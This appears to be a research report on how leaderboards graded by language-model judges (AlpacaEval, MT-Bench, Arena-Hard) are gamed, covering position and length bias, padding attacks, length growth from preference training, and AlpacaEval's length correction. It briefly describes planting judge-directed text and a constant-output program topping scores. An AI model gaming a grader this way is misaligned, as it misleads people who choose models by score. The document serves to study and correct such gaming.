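# Gaming of leaderboards graded by language models: AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard

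## How a language model grades a leaderboard

AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard-Auto are public leaderboards for chat models, which are language models that answer questions and follow instructions. Every model on a leaderboard answers the same fixed set of questions, and a strong language model called the judge, usually one of OpenAI's GPT-4 family, grades the answers. Researchers at Stanford released AlpacaEval in May 2023. A group centred on UC Berkeley released MT-Bench in June 2023 and Arena-Hard-Auto in April 2024. The Berkeley group also built Chatbot Arena, where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The automatic leaderboards are in effect cheap substitutes for those votes.

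A model can climb such a leaderboard for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its answers. Longer answers help, and heavier formatting, training on preferences that resemble the judge's, and text that misleads the judge can help too. In one experiment, a program that returned the same irrelevant text to every question reached top scores. These methods all exploit the way the leaderboards turn a judge's output into a number.

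### Why developers wanted automatic grading

Older benchmarks mostly consist of questions with a short correct answer that a script can check. Chat models also get open-ended requests, such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii. These have no answer key, and metrics that count the overlap between an answer and a reference text work badly on them. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, add that multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, barely distinguish a chat model from the base model it was trained from, although users strongly prefer the chat model. People can compare the models' answers directly, but this is slow and costs money.

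AlpacaEval's documentation gives the time and cost of grading by people and by models. Crowd workers at $21 an hour needed roughly ten hours and $300 for 1,000 comparisons of two answers. The first GPT-4 judge did the same work in 24 minutes for $13.60, and a full run of version 2.0 takes under three minutes and costs less than $10. A team that wants to compare a dozen intermediate versions of a model in a week can only do so with a model as the judge. AlpacaEval began as a development metric of this sort for Stanford's Alpaca model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) rules out Chatbot Arena for the same job because running many live human evaluations is too expensive.

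Collecting human votes also takes time. A new model has no votes on its first day and needs thousands before it can be ranked. This delay is still a reason to score with a model in 2026. Arena, as the human-vote leaderboard is now called, gives new models a provisional score from a reward model, a model trained to predict which answer people will prefer. This produces a ranking in under an hour instead of days, and human votes then update it.

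To test whether GPT-4's judgements match people's, Zheng and colleagues had 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of MT-Bench answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, both figures fall to around 65%. GPT-4's agreement with humans ranged from 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for models far apart. The judge is therefore least reliable when comparing closely matched models, where most contests for rank take place.

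### From answers to a score

MT-Bench has the simplest procedure. It has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding, and each question has a follow-up. In one, the model writes a blog post about Hawaii and then rewrites it so that every sentence begins with the letter A. GPT-4 grades one model at a time and gives each of the two turns a score from 1 to 10, so a model's result is the mean of 160 scores. Zheng and colleagues report 8.99 for GPT-4, 7.94 for GPT-3.5, 6.39 for their own open model Vicuna-13B and 2.61 for LLaMA-13B, the base model for Vicuna. They graded models individually because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. They acknowledge that a grader that sees only one answer may miss small differences, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparisons do if the judge model changes.

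For each of 805 instructions, most of them fairly simple, AlpacaEval's judge compares the entry's answer with that of a reference model, which is the same for every entry. The win rate is the judge's average preference for the entry's answers, from 0 to 100%. The first version used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the reference. It soon proved too weak, since GPT-4 had a win rate of 95.3% against it and Anthropic's Claude 88.4%. Version 2.0, released in January 2024, replaced it with GPT-4 Preview (11/06), the GPT-4 Turbo model of November 2023, and also made GPT-4 Turbo the judge.

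Arena-Hard-Auto v0.1 also compares answers, but on harder questions. According to *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the announcement by the Berkeley-led group LMSYS, the team started with 200,000 queries that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena and used software to sort them into more than 4,000 topics. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo then rated each query on seven criteria, such as specificity, complexity and technical accuracy. The team kept 250 topics whose queries averaged at least six out of seven and drew two queries from each, for a total of 500 prompts, mostly technical problems.

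The opponent on this board is GPT-4-0314, the GPT-4 release of March 2023. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, first writes its own answer to the prompt and then chooses one of five labels, running from "A is much better" through "about equal" to "B is much better". A heavy defeat costs an entry more than a narrow one. Each prompt is played twice with the answers in swapped positions, for 1,000 judgments per entry at a cost of about $25. LMSYS then fits a Bradley-Terry model, the statistical model that also underlies the Chatbot Arena ranking. It gives every model *i* a strength β such that

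P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_i − β_j)).

The published score is the win rate against GPT-4-0314 that these strengths imply, with GPT-4-0314 itself at 50 by construction.

A model's score depends on the judge as well as on the model's answers. When LMSYS had Claude 3 Opus grade the same answers in place of GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus's own score rose from 60.4 to 71.8, and the score of Yi-34B-Chat, an open model with no tie to Anthropic, doubled from 23.1 to 46.6. LMSYS kept GPT-4 Turbo as the judge because its ranking was much closer to the human one.

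### One comparison in AlpacaEval 2.0

AlpacaEval's set includes the instruction "How did US states get their names?" The reference model's answer is already on file. The submitter runs the new model on the instruction to get a second answer.

The AlpacaEval software puts the instruction and both answers into a fixed prompt template, labeling the answers with placeholders instead of model names. It randomizes which answer goes first, but derives the random choice from the instruction so that a rerun produces the same order.

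The template includes an instruction to reply with a single token, the unit of text that a language model produces at each step. Before choosing a token, the model computes a probability for every possible one. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses these probabilities, called "logprobs" in the documentation because they are in logarithmic form, rather than only the chosen token. After undoing the shuffling of the answers, the software has the judge's probability of choosing the entry's answer, a number between 0 and 1. Two identical answers count as one half.

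The last step is the average over all 805 instructions. Dubois and colleagues write it as

win rate(*m*, *b*) = 100 · E_x[ *f*(z_m, z_b, *x*) ],

where *x* is an instruction, z_m and z_b are the answers of the evaluated model and the reference model, *f* is the judge's preference for z_m, and E_x is the average over instructions. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and if the two models trade places the win rate becomes 100% minus its old value.

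The use of probabilities makes a difference, as a toy example with three invented instructions shows.

| Instruction | Judge's preference for the entry | Preference rounded to a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | win |
| 2 | 0.2 | loss |
| 3 | 0.4 | loss |
| Result | 50% win rate | one win in three |

The entry loses two comparisons out of three and still ties with the reference model, because it won once by a wide margin and one of its losses was close. An entry can also raise its win rate without winning more comparisons. If a change of style raised the third preference from 0.4 to 0.49, the win rate would go from 50% to 53%. Small, consistent shifts in the judge's preferences therefore add up over 805 instructions. Under the binary verdicts of version 1.0, only a shift that changed the winner of a comparison would have counted.

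### What moves the judge besides quality

The order of the two answers has a large effect on the judge's verdict. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had two judges compare answers to 80 questions from Vicuna-13B, ChatGPT and a weaker model, Alpaca-13B, with each pair shown in both orders. The prompt included an instruction not to let the order influence the judgment.

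| Judge | Vicuna-13B against | Vicuna wins when placed first | Vicuna wins when placed second | Questions on which the order changed the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90% | 42 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |

The most quoted result is in the first row, where the judge was ChatGPT, a much weaker grader than the leaderboards use. Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 66 of the 80 questions when its answers came second, but on only two when the same answers came first. GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer instead and was more consistent, though it still contradicted itself on nearly half of the questions when the opponents were close. When Vicuna faced Alpaca, the order hardly affected GPT-4's verdicts, probably because the gap in quality was too wide.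 Zheng and colleagues found a similar bias in a deliberately hard test, in which GPT-4 compared pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question. GPT-4 gave a consistent result in 65% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 30%.

Better prompting helps somewhat. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 explain its judgement before giving scores, sampled this three times with the two answers in each order, and averaged the scores. GPT-4's agreement with the majority of three human annotators rose from 52.7% to 62.5%. The annotators averaged 71.7%, which is slightly inflated because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority.

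Position bias has been easier for the leaderboards to handle than bias toward length or layout. MT-Bench's single-answer grading has no order to swap, Arena-Hard-Auto judges each pair in both orders, and AlpacaEval randomizes the order, which spreads the advantage over both sides and leaves only noise. Length and layout are harder to deal with because entrants control them completely, whereas they can't choose where their answers appear.

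AlpacaEval's maintainers measured the preference for longer answers and for lists on about 650 instructions, each with four human judgments. When two answers differed by more than 30 characters, version 1.0's GPT-4 judge preferred the longer one with probability 0.68, and humans did with probability 0.64. When only one answer contained a list, the judge preferred it with probability 0.69, and humans did with probability 0.61. The maintainers also tested a rule that always picks the longer answer. It matched the human majority 62.2% of the time, only seven percentage points below the GPT-4 judge's 69.2%. A single human annotator matched the majority 65.7% of the time.

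These numbers do not prove that the judge errs, because longer answers often contain more and a list can make an answer easier to use. People showed nearly the same preferences, so the maintainers at first did not correct for length or style. They suspected, however, that part of the human preference came from their own annotation process, since they found that crowd workers often favour style over factual accuracy. The judge's preference for length also depends on the prompt. GPT-4 preferred longer answers with probability 0.74 when given the Vicuna project's prompt and 0.60 when given an earlier Stanford prompt. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, the single-token reply and the use of probabilities in version 2.0 reduced the length bias further, which the maintainers had not expected.

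Dubois and colleagues changed their minds because AlpacaEval was being used as a leaderboard. They write that AI systems could exploit the uncontrolled biases to a significant degree, in ways that human biases would probably not have allowed. They explain that when answers aren't written with the judge in mind, length correlates with quality and helps predict what people prefer. Once developers optimise for the score, they can lengthen answers without improving them, which weakens the correlation that made the judge look accurate.

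### Separability

A leaderboard also needs to distinguish between models. LMSYS measured this with separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. It computed the intervals by bootstrapping, which here meant resampling the existing judgments with replacement 100 times and recomputing every score each time to see how much it varied.

In April 2024, LMSYS compared how well four leaderboards separated 20 leading models, which make 190 pairs. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the pairs (43), AlpacaEval 2.0 with its later length correction 83.2%, Chatbot Arena's human votes 85.8%, and Arena-Hard-Auto 87.4% (166). LMSYS built Arena-Hard-Auto, which did best, but it also built MT-Bench, and a gap this large is hard to attribute to the choice of models. A developer who had slightly improved a model would usually have been unable to tell from its MT-Bench score.

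High separability does not protect against gaming. A judge that consistently favors long answers will separate verbose models from terse ones with high confidence, and bootstrapping cannot detect this because every resample contains the same bias. LMSYS acknowledges the general point when it warns that a benchmark should not be "confidently incorrect". A finely graded leaderboard may even make a small artificial gain more rewarding. On the first Arena-Hard-Auto table, four models scored between 36.1 and 37.9. Their intervals overlapped, so they were statistically tied, but the table still ranked them, and two extra points would have moved the last of the four to first among them.

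### Entering a board, and what counts as gaming

According to AlpacaEval's leaderboard page, submitters run their own model on the evaluation set, have the judge grade the outputs, and open a pull request, a proposed change to the project's public code repository, with the model's configuration and results. These results are listed as community entries. An entry is verified once a maintainer has regenerated the outputs and scored them again. By the spring of 2024 the community had added more than 100 models. The instructions, template and reference answers are public, and nothing prevents a submitter from scoring twenty variants privately and submitting only the best.

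A good grade was useful publicity. In March 2023, before any of these leaderboards existed, the Berkeley group launched Vicuna with a post whose title included a judge's verdict: "Vicuna: An Open-Source Chatbot Impressing GPT-4 with 90%* ChatGPT Quality". The MT-Bench paper is an extended version of that post. A small team with an open model had few other ways to compare itself publicly with OpenAI. For a few dollars of judging, it could get a score in the same column as GPT-4's, and anyone choosing a model to download could read that score without knowing how the judge had arrived at it.

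In this report, gaming means raising a score without a matching gain in answer quality, whether or not anyone intended it. A submitter might game a leaderboard deliberately by adding a hidden instruction to write at length, or by planting text in the answers that is meant for the judge and is of no use to a reader. Unintended gaming can result from ordinary development. Suppose a team trains several versions of a model, scores each on AlpacaEval, keeps the highest and repeats. If the judge favours longer answers, the surviving versions will write longer answers, even though no one on the team intended this. The two kinds of gaming look alike on the leaderboard, but a rule against manipulation can deter only people who know they are manipulating, while a statistical correction applies to both.

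It can be hard to tell whether a rise in score is gaming. Zheng and colleagues trained one version of Vicuna-7B on only about 3,000 selected conversations and another on their full data, which had some 77 times as much text. The two scored almost the same on MT-Bench, 5.95 and 6.00, while the base model scored 2.74. On MMLU, the small-data version scored 37.3, barely above the base model's 35.2, and the full-data version scored 47.1. By their account, a few thousand conversations had taught the model a style preferred by GPT-4, "or approximately human". If people also like the style, part of the rise is a real improvement to a chat model, even if the model knows no more than before. Measuring that part requires a standard independent of the judge, which for these leaderboards has been the human votes of Chatbot Arena.

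## How longer answers raised win rates

### Asking the same model for more words

The cheapest way to get longer answers from a model is to ask for them. Dubois and colleagues ran six models on AlpacaEval three times each. In one run the models got no extra instruction. In another the prompt included the line "Answer with as much detail as possible", and in the third it asked for answers as concise as possible that still contained all the necessary information. The questions, the judge and the reference answers stayed the same throughout. These are the raw win rates, before any correction for length:

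| Model | Concise | No instruction | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview (11/06) | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4-0613 | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

GPT-4 Preview is also the reference model, so the first row shows it competing against its own ordinary answers. Adding one sentence that asked for detail raised its win rate by 14 points, while asking for brevity lowered it by 27. The effect was large enough to change the rankings. Claude 2.1 trailed Mixtral when neither had an extra instruction, but it would have led by six points if a submitter had added the request for detail to Claude's prompt alone. Alpaca-7B, a much weaker model, gained almost nothing, presumably because it had little useful detail to add.

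Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) varied length in finer steps in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They had GPT-4 Preview answer the AlpacaEval instructions within five word-count ranges and compared its answers with the usual reference answers, which average 364 words.

| Words requested | Average words written | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% |
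| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% |

The win rate rose steeply until the answers were about twice as long as the reference, then fell slightly. Hu and colleagues also wrote a prompt that asked for relevant, logical and richly detailed answers. It raised the win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 15.5% to 29.9%, and that of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, from 34.3% to 56.5%, which is higher than the reference model's default answers scored.

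However, neither experiment isolates the effect of length. A model that gives more detail adds examples, steps and qualifications, and a reader may want some of them. Testing for a preference for length itself requires adding words without adding content.

### Padding without content

Zheng and colleagues tested judges with what they called the "repetitive list" attack. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased list before the original one, so an answer with five items now had ten. A judge failed if it rated the padded answer above the original answer.

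Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). All the judges declared a tie when they saw two identical answers, so they could recognise equal content when the wording was also the same. The sample is small, but the difference between 21 failures and two is too large to be due to chance.

GPT-4 Turbo, which replaced GPT-4 as AlpacaEval's judge, seems to resist crude padding too. When Hu and colleagues repeated each of GPT-4 Preview's answers three times, the win rate against the unrepeated answers fell below 50%. Answers that GPT-4 Preview had filled with broad, unrelated details also did worse than its ordinary ones. Padding could therefore raise an entrant's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 only if the extra text was new and looked relevant.

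The same judge was easier to sway with text that looked relevant. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes a tournament in which models argued for opposing answers before a GPT-4 Turbo judge and were told to write 100, 200 or 300 words. The debaters' ratings rose with the word count, which the paper attributes to a preference for longer arguments over shorter, more truthful ones. A debater with 300 words also has room for more evidence, so some of the rise may reflect better arguments.

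The size and direction of the length preference depend on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared judges on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three of the judges, including Llama, favoured the longer version, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter version at −0.12. A correction fitted to one judge's length bias may therefore be wrong for the judge that replaces it. Every judge, however, preferred a complete answer to a truncated copy of it in at least 88% of cases.

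### How training made answers longer

Most developers' models grew wordier during preference training, the stage that teaches a model which kinds of answer people like, without the developers ever adding a line asking for detail. In the classic version, developers collect pairs of answers, label the better one in each pair, and train a reward model on the labels. They then use reinforcement learning to push the chat model towards high-reward answers, with a penalty to stop it from drifting too far from its starting point.

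In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length. They trained seven-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences: WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to questions), Stack (votes on technical answers) and RLCD (machine-generated preferences about dialogue). Answers became longer on all three, with the average on WebGPT rising from 100 tokens to 230.

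To separate the effect of length from other effects on reward, the researchers sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each bin. Any gain within a bin came from something other than length. Such gains made up 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack model's answers were already close to the length limit before training, so they had less room to grow.

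Singhal and colleagues then threw the reward model away and rewarded length alone, using the formula

R*(y) = 1 − | len(y)/L − 1 |,

where len(y) is the length of the answer and L a target. The reward is highest when the answer hits the target exactly. They scored the resulting models with a panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, which compared each trained model with its own starting point.

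| Preference data | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% |

A formula that scored answers only on length did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences. The simulated annotators may have a length bias, as Singhal and colleagues concede, but they apparently did more than count words. The length-trained WebGPT model averaged only 118 tokens, whereas picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained model gave 141 tokens and a win rate of just 48%. Training for length evidently changed how the model wrote as well as how much. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged repetition, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

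The reward models learned a preference for longer answers from the training data and exaggerated it. A rule that always chooses the longer answer matches only 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD, yet the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The reward models learned little from most of the training pairs, and in the few they learned confidently, the preferred answer tended to be the longer one. Hu and colleagues found the same preference in all ten of the commonly used reward models they tested. On average, each model scored GPT-4 Preview's detailed answers above its ordinary ones, and its concise answers lowest.

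When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data so that neither the preferred nor the rejected answers were systematically longer, the model wrote shorter answers after training than before. It also won 57% of comparisons with the model trained in the standard way. The same fix failed on RLCD, where the reward model's scores still correlated strongly with length.

By early 2024 many open-model developers had switched to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. DPO also lengthens answers. Hu and colleagues compared Tülu 2, a family of open models, with and without DPO. At 70 billion parameters, DPO made answers 45% longer on average and raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.3 points. Most of the gain remained when the reference answers were similar in length to the model's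 own. It fell to 7.0 points for the 70-billion-parameter model and from 4.7 to 3.2 points for the smallest.

### The long entries of early 2024

Dubois and colleagues published a snapshot of the AlpacaEval 2.0 board from 19 March 2024, from which these entries come.

| Entry | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview (reference) | 2,049 | 50.0% |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best-of-16 | 2,616 | 34.9% |
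| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% |
| pairrm-Yi-34B-Chat | 2,195 | 31.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% |
| GPT-4-0613 | 1,140 | 15.8% |
| Guanaco-13B | 1,774 | 3.5% |

The Snorkel and Contextual entries, both built on an open seven-billion-parameter model, ranked second and third by raw win rate, ahead of Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, which ranked seventh. Snorkel's answers were nearly twice as long as Claude's. The reference model also gave long answers, which put entries with short answers, such as GPT-4-0613, at a disadvantage.

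According to the model card, the data company Snorkel AI started with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and had it write five answers to each of 20,000 prompts. PairRM, a small public model that ranks answers, then sorted them. Snorkel applied DPO with the top answer as preferred and the bottom answer as rejected, and repeated the cycle three times, each time starting from the newly trained model. The resulting model scored 30.2%. For the best-of-16 entry, it wrote 16 answers to every AlpacaEval question and PairRM chose which one to submit, which added 4.6 points without further training.

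No step in this recipe requires long answers, but if PairRM prefers them, each round of DPO moves the model a little further towards writing them, and the final selection applies the same preference again. The model card had already listed this as a possible reason for the high rank. Snorkel AI's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* (2024) states more definitely that both the reward model and AlpacaEval favoured longer responses, and that this encouraged the model to write them. Snorkel asked AlpacaEval's maintainers to adjust scores for length, a change that later lowered its entry's score by almost five points.

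Contextual AI started from the same Mistral model and reused Snorkel's training data, so PairRM's rankings also shaped its entry. It replaced DPO with its own method, KTO, which learns from answers individually marked as desirable or undesirable instead of from pairs. Like Snorkel, it ran three rounds of training. The two entries' average answer lengths were within 100 characters of each other, and their win rates were within two percentage points. Because the entries share training data, they are closer to one piece of evidence about length than to two.

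Dubois and colleagues found that open models with preference training lost the most ranks after the length correction. They call this consistent with the hypothesis that open models had exploited the judge's length bias. A training recipe like Snorkel's could have led a model to exploit that bias without anyone intending it.

Length alone was not enough for a high rank. Guanaco-13B wrote longer answers than Claude 3 Opus but won only 3.5% of the time. Length also doesn't explain all the gains from best-of-n. Samba-CoE-v0.2's win rate rose from 21.8% to 27.0% with best-of-16, while its answers grew by only 7%.

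### Is length a bias or information?

Hu and colleagues object to calling the judge's preference a bias towards length. They argue that length is only the visible surface of something readers legitimately value, and propose that the quality of an answer *z* to an instruction *x*, as seen by an annotator *e*, breaks down as

Q_e(z|x) ∝ D_e(z|x) + H_e(z|x).

Desirability (D) is the probability that the annotator accepts the answer. It depends on qualities such as consistency and lack of toxicity, not on length. Information mass (H) is the amount of information in the answer, estimated with conditional entropy, which measures how much of the text can't be predicted from its context. Repeating an answer three times leaves H unchanged but lowers D, so the win rate falls. Adding relevant detail raises H and the win rate.

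Their best evidence is a study with 25people who worked or did research in the technology industry. Participants were given the same instructions as the judge and compared GPT-4 Preview's answers under different prompts with the ordinary reference answers.

| Prompt given to GPT-4 Preview | Win rate from the judge | Win rate from people |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% |
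| Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2% | 66.7% |

Going from concise to detailed answers raised the win rate by 50 points with the judge and 51 with people. People were harsher on concise answers than the judge was, and the same held for Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. If the judge's preference for detailed answers is a mistake, these participants made it too. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reanalysed the public MT-Bench judgements and found a strong correlation between answer length and win rate for both the model judge and Zheng and colleagues' expert labellers.

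AlpacaEval's maintainers had seen the same pattern in their own crowd workers but suspected the annotation process. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, they had only 16 such workers. Hu and colleagues' participants knew the field better, so careless crowd work is a less convincing explanation for their votes. But people can prefer an answer without checking it, and a reader comparing two answers side by side can easily assume the fuller one is better informed.

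In the maintainers' data, the rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the human majority on 62% of individual comparisons but ranked models poorly. Its ranking had a correlation of only 0.27 with the human ranking, against 0.97 for the GPT-4 judge. Both correlations are rough because they cover only nine models, but the gap suggests that length predicts which of two answers people will pick much better than it predicts which model they prefer overall.

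Information mass is also a weaker concept than its name suggests. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with five word ranges, the longest answers had six times as many words as the shortest but only 26% more entropy. Entropy does not distinguish true details from invented ones, or useful details from irrelevant ones. Because desirability is defined as the probability of acceptance, it can be used to explain any result that entropy does not, such as the drop in win rate beyond 800 words. One of Hu and colleagues' own examples fits the bias account better. The instruction asked whether a tweet was offensive, and GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 500 words over a much shorter reference answer that people preferred.

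On the evidence so far, the judge's choices mostly matched people's when a capable model added relevant detail, but sometimes differed when the question was simple. None of these studies had anyone verify the added content, so it is still unclear whether the answers people preferred were better.

Dubois and colleagues' argument for removing the effect of length does not depend on whether readers prefer longer answers. They argue that people read a leaderboard as a ranking of models, not of models together with their prompts. Any entrant can add a sentence to the prompt asking for more detail. A win rate that moves from 23% to 64% with the wording of the prompt is a poor guide to which model to download, even if every reader welcomed the longer answers.

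## Correcting win rates for length

AlpacaEval's length correction estimates what an entry's win rate would be if its answers were the same length as the reference model's. Dubois and colleagues make this estimate with a regression on the judge's existing preferences, so it requires no new answers or grading. The length-controlled win rate is the default score, according to AlpacaEval's documentation, and the website also shows the raw win rate.

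### The regression

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a variable that carries part of a cause's effect. Replacing one model with another changes the judge's preference directly, because the answers are better or worse, and indirectly, because they are longer or shorter. The purpose of the correction is to keep the direct effect and remove the indirect one. It uses a logistic regression, which adds up several terms and converts the sum *t* into a probability with the function logistic(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*t*):

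q(y = 1) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m,b · tanh( (len(z_m) − len(z_b)) / s ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ).

Here q(y = 1) is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the entry's answer. As before, *m* is the entry, *b* the reference model, *x* the instruction, and z_m and z_b the two answers. The other symbols belong to three terms:

- **Model:** θ_m and θ_b are the strengths of the entry and the reference model, regardless of length and instruction.
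- **Length:** len(z_m) − len(z_b) is the difference in length between the two answers, and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ_m,b measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference in this pairing.
- **Instruction:** γ_x is the difficulty of instruction *x* for the reference model, and ψ_m and ψ_b measure how much each model's chances depend on that difficulty. An entry may do relatively well on coding questions, for example, because the reference model is weak there.

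The function tanh compresses any number into the range from −1 to 1. It is almost a straight line near zero and almost flat above 2 or below −2. Extra length therefore matters most when the two answers are about equally long, and hardly at all when one is much longer. The formula divides by the standard deviation without subtracting an average, so two answers of equal length give a length term of exactly zero.

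The correction deletes the length term and averages the remaining prediction over all instructions:

length-controlled win rate(*m*, *b*) = 100 · E_x[ logistic( θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ) ].

In an invented example with one instruction, the instruction term is zero, the length coefficient is 0.9, and the model term is −0.4, which means the entry is somewhat weaker than the reference model.

| Entry's answer compared with the reference | Length term | Predicted preference | Without the length term |
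|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation shorter | −0.69 | 25% | 40% |
| Same length | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| One standard deviation longer | 0.69 | 57% | 40% |
| Two standard deviations longer | 0.87 | 61% | 40% |

With answers one standard deviation longer, the sum is −0.4 + 0.9 × tanh(1) = 0.29, which gives a preference of 57%. Removing the length term leaves −0.4, or 40%, so the entry had looked better than the reference model only because its answers were longer. A second standard deviation of length would have added just four points.

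The corrected score still behaves like a win rate, because all three terms are zero when a model is compared with itself and change sign when the two models are swapped. The fitted regression can also predict the result between any two entries, even though the judge compared each of them only with the reference model.

### Fitting each entry separately

One entry's results give little information about how hard an instruction is, so Dubois and colleagues first fit a joint regression to all entries, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at 1, to estimate the difficulties γ_x. They then keep these values and fit θ, φ and ψ separately for each entry. For M entries and N instructions, they estimate 3M + N parameters from M × N judgments, which is 1,189 parameters from 103,040 judgments for 128 entries and AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. To limit overfitting, they penalise large weights and use five-fold cross-validation,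 which repeatedly fits the regression on four-fifths of the data and checks it on the rest.

With separate fits, adding a new model does not change the scores already on the leaderboard, and the effect of length can differ from one model to another.

The correction depends on variation within each entry's answers. The regression estimates φ, the effect of length, by checking whether the entry did better on instructions where its answers were longer relative to the reference. If all of its answers were far longer than the reference's, the tanh would be close to 1 every time, and the regression could hardly distinguish an effect of length from a high θ, the term for the entry's quality. If a model writes longer answers on the subjects it knows best, the regression may also attribute some of the effect of its knowledge to length.

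### What happened to the scores

Dubois and colleagues applied the correction to the six models they had prompted for concise or detailed answers. It narrowed GPT-4 Preview's win-rate range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%.

| Model | Concise | No instruction | Detailed | Raw gain from asking for detail | Gain after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview (11/06) | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% | 14.3 | 1.6 |
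| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% | 6.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% | 8.7 | 5.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | 15.8% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.5% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The correction worked best for GPT-4 Preview and Mixtral. Claude 2.1 kept more than half of its gain, so a submitter could still gain five points by adding one sentence to the prompt. Asking for brevity also still lowered scores. GPT-4-0613 lost 6.4 points from it before the correction and 8.6 points after, although the loss shrank relative to the model's ordinary score. Dubois and colleagues measure gameability in this relative way, as the standard deviation across the three prompts divided by the win rate, and it fell from about 25% to 10%. Some of the remaining variation may be justified, because a short answer can omit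 something useful and a correction for length alone shouldn't restore credit for missing content.

On the leaderboard of 19 March 2024, the correction raised the scores of most leading entries, because their answers were shorter than the reference model's average of 2,049 characters.

| Entry | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
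| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5, to 2nd |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 1,549 | 26.5% | 36.6% | up 5, to 4th |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | up 10, to 7th |
| Samba-CoE-v0.2, best-of-16 | 1,578 | 27.0% | 31.5% | unchanged at 8th |
| GPT-4-0613 | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20, to 9th |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best-of-16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8, to 10th |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | down 8, to 11th |
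| pairrm-Yi-34B-Chat | 2,195 | 31.2% | 28.8% | down 8, to 12th |

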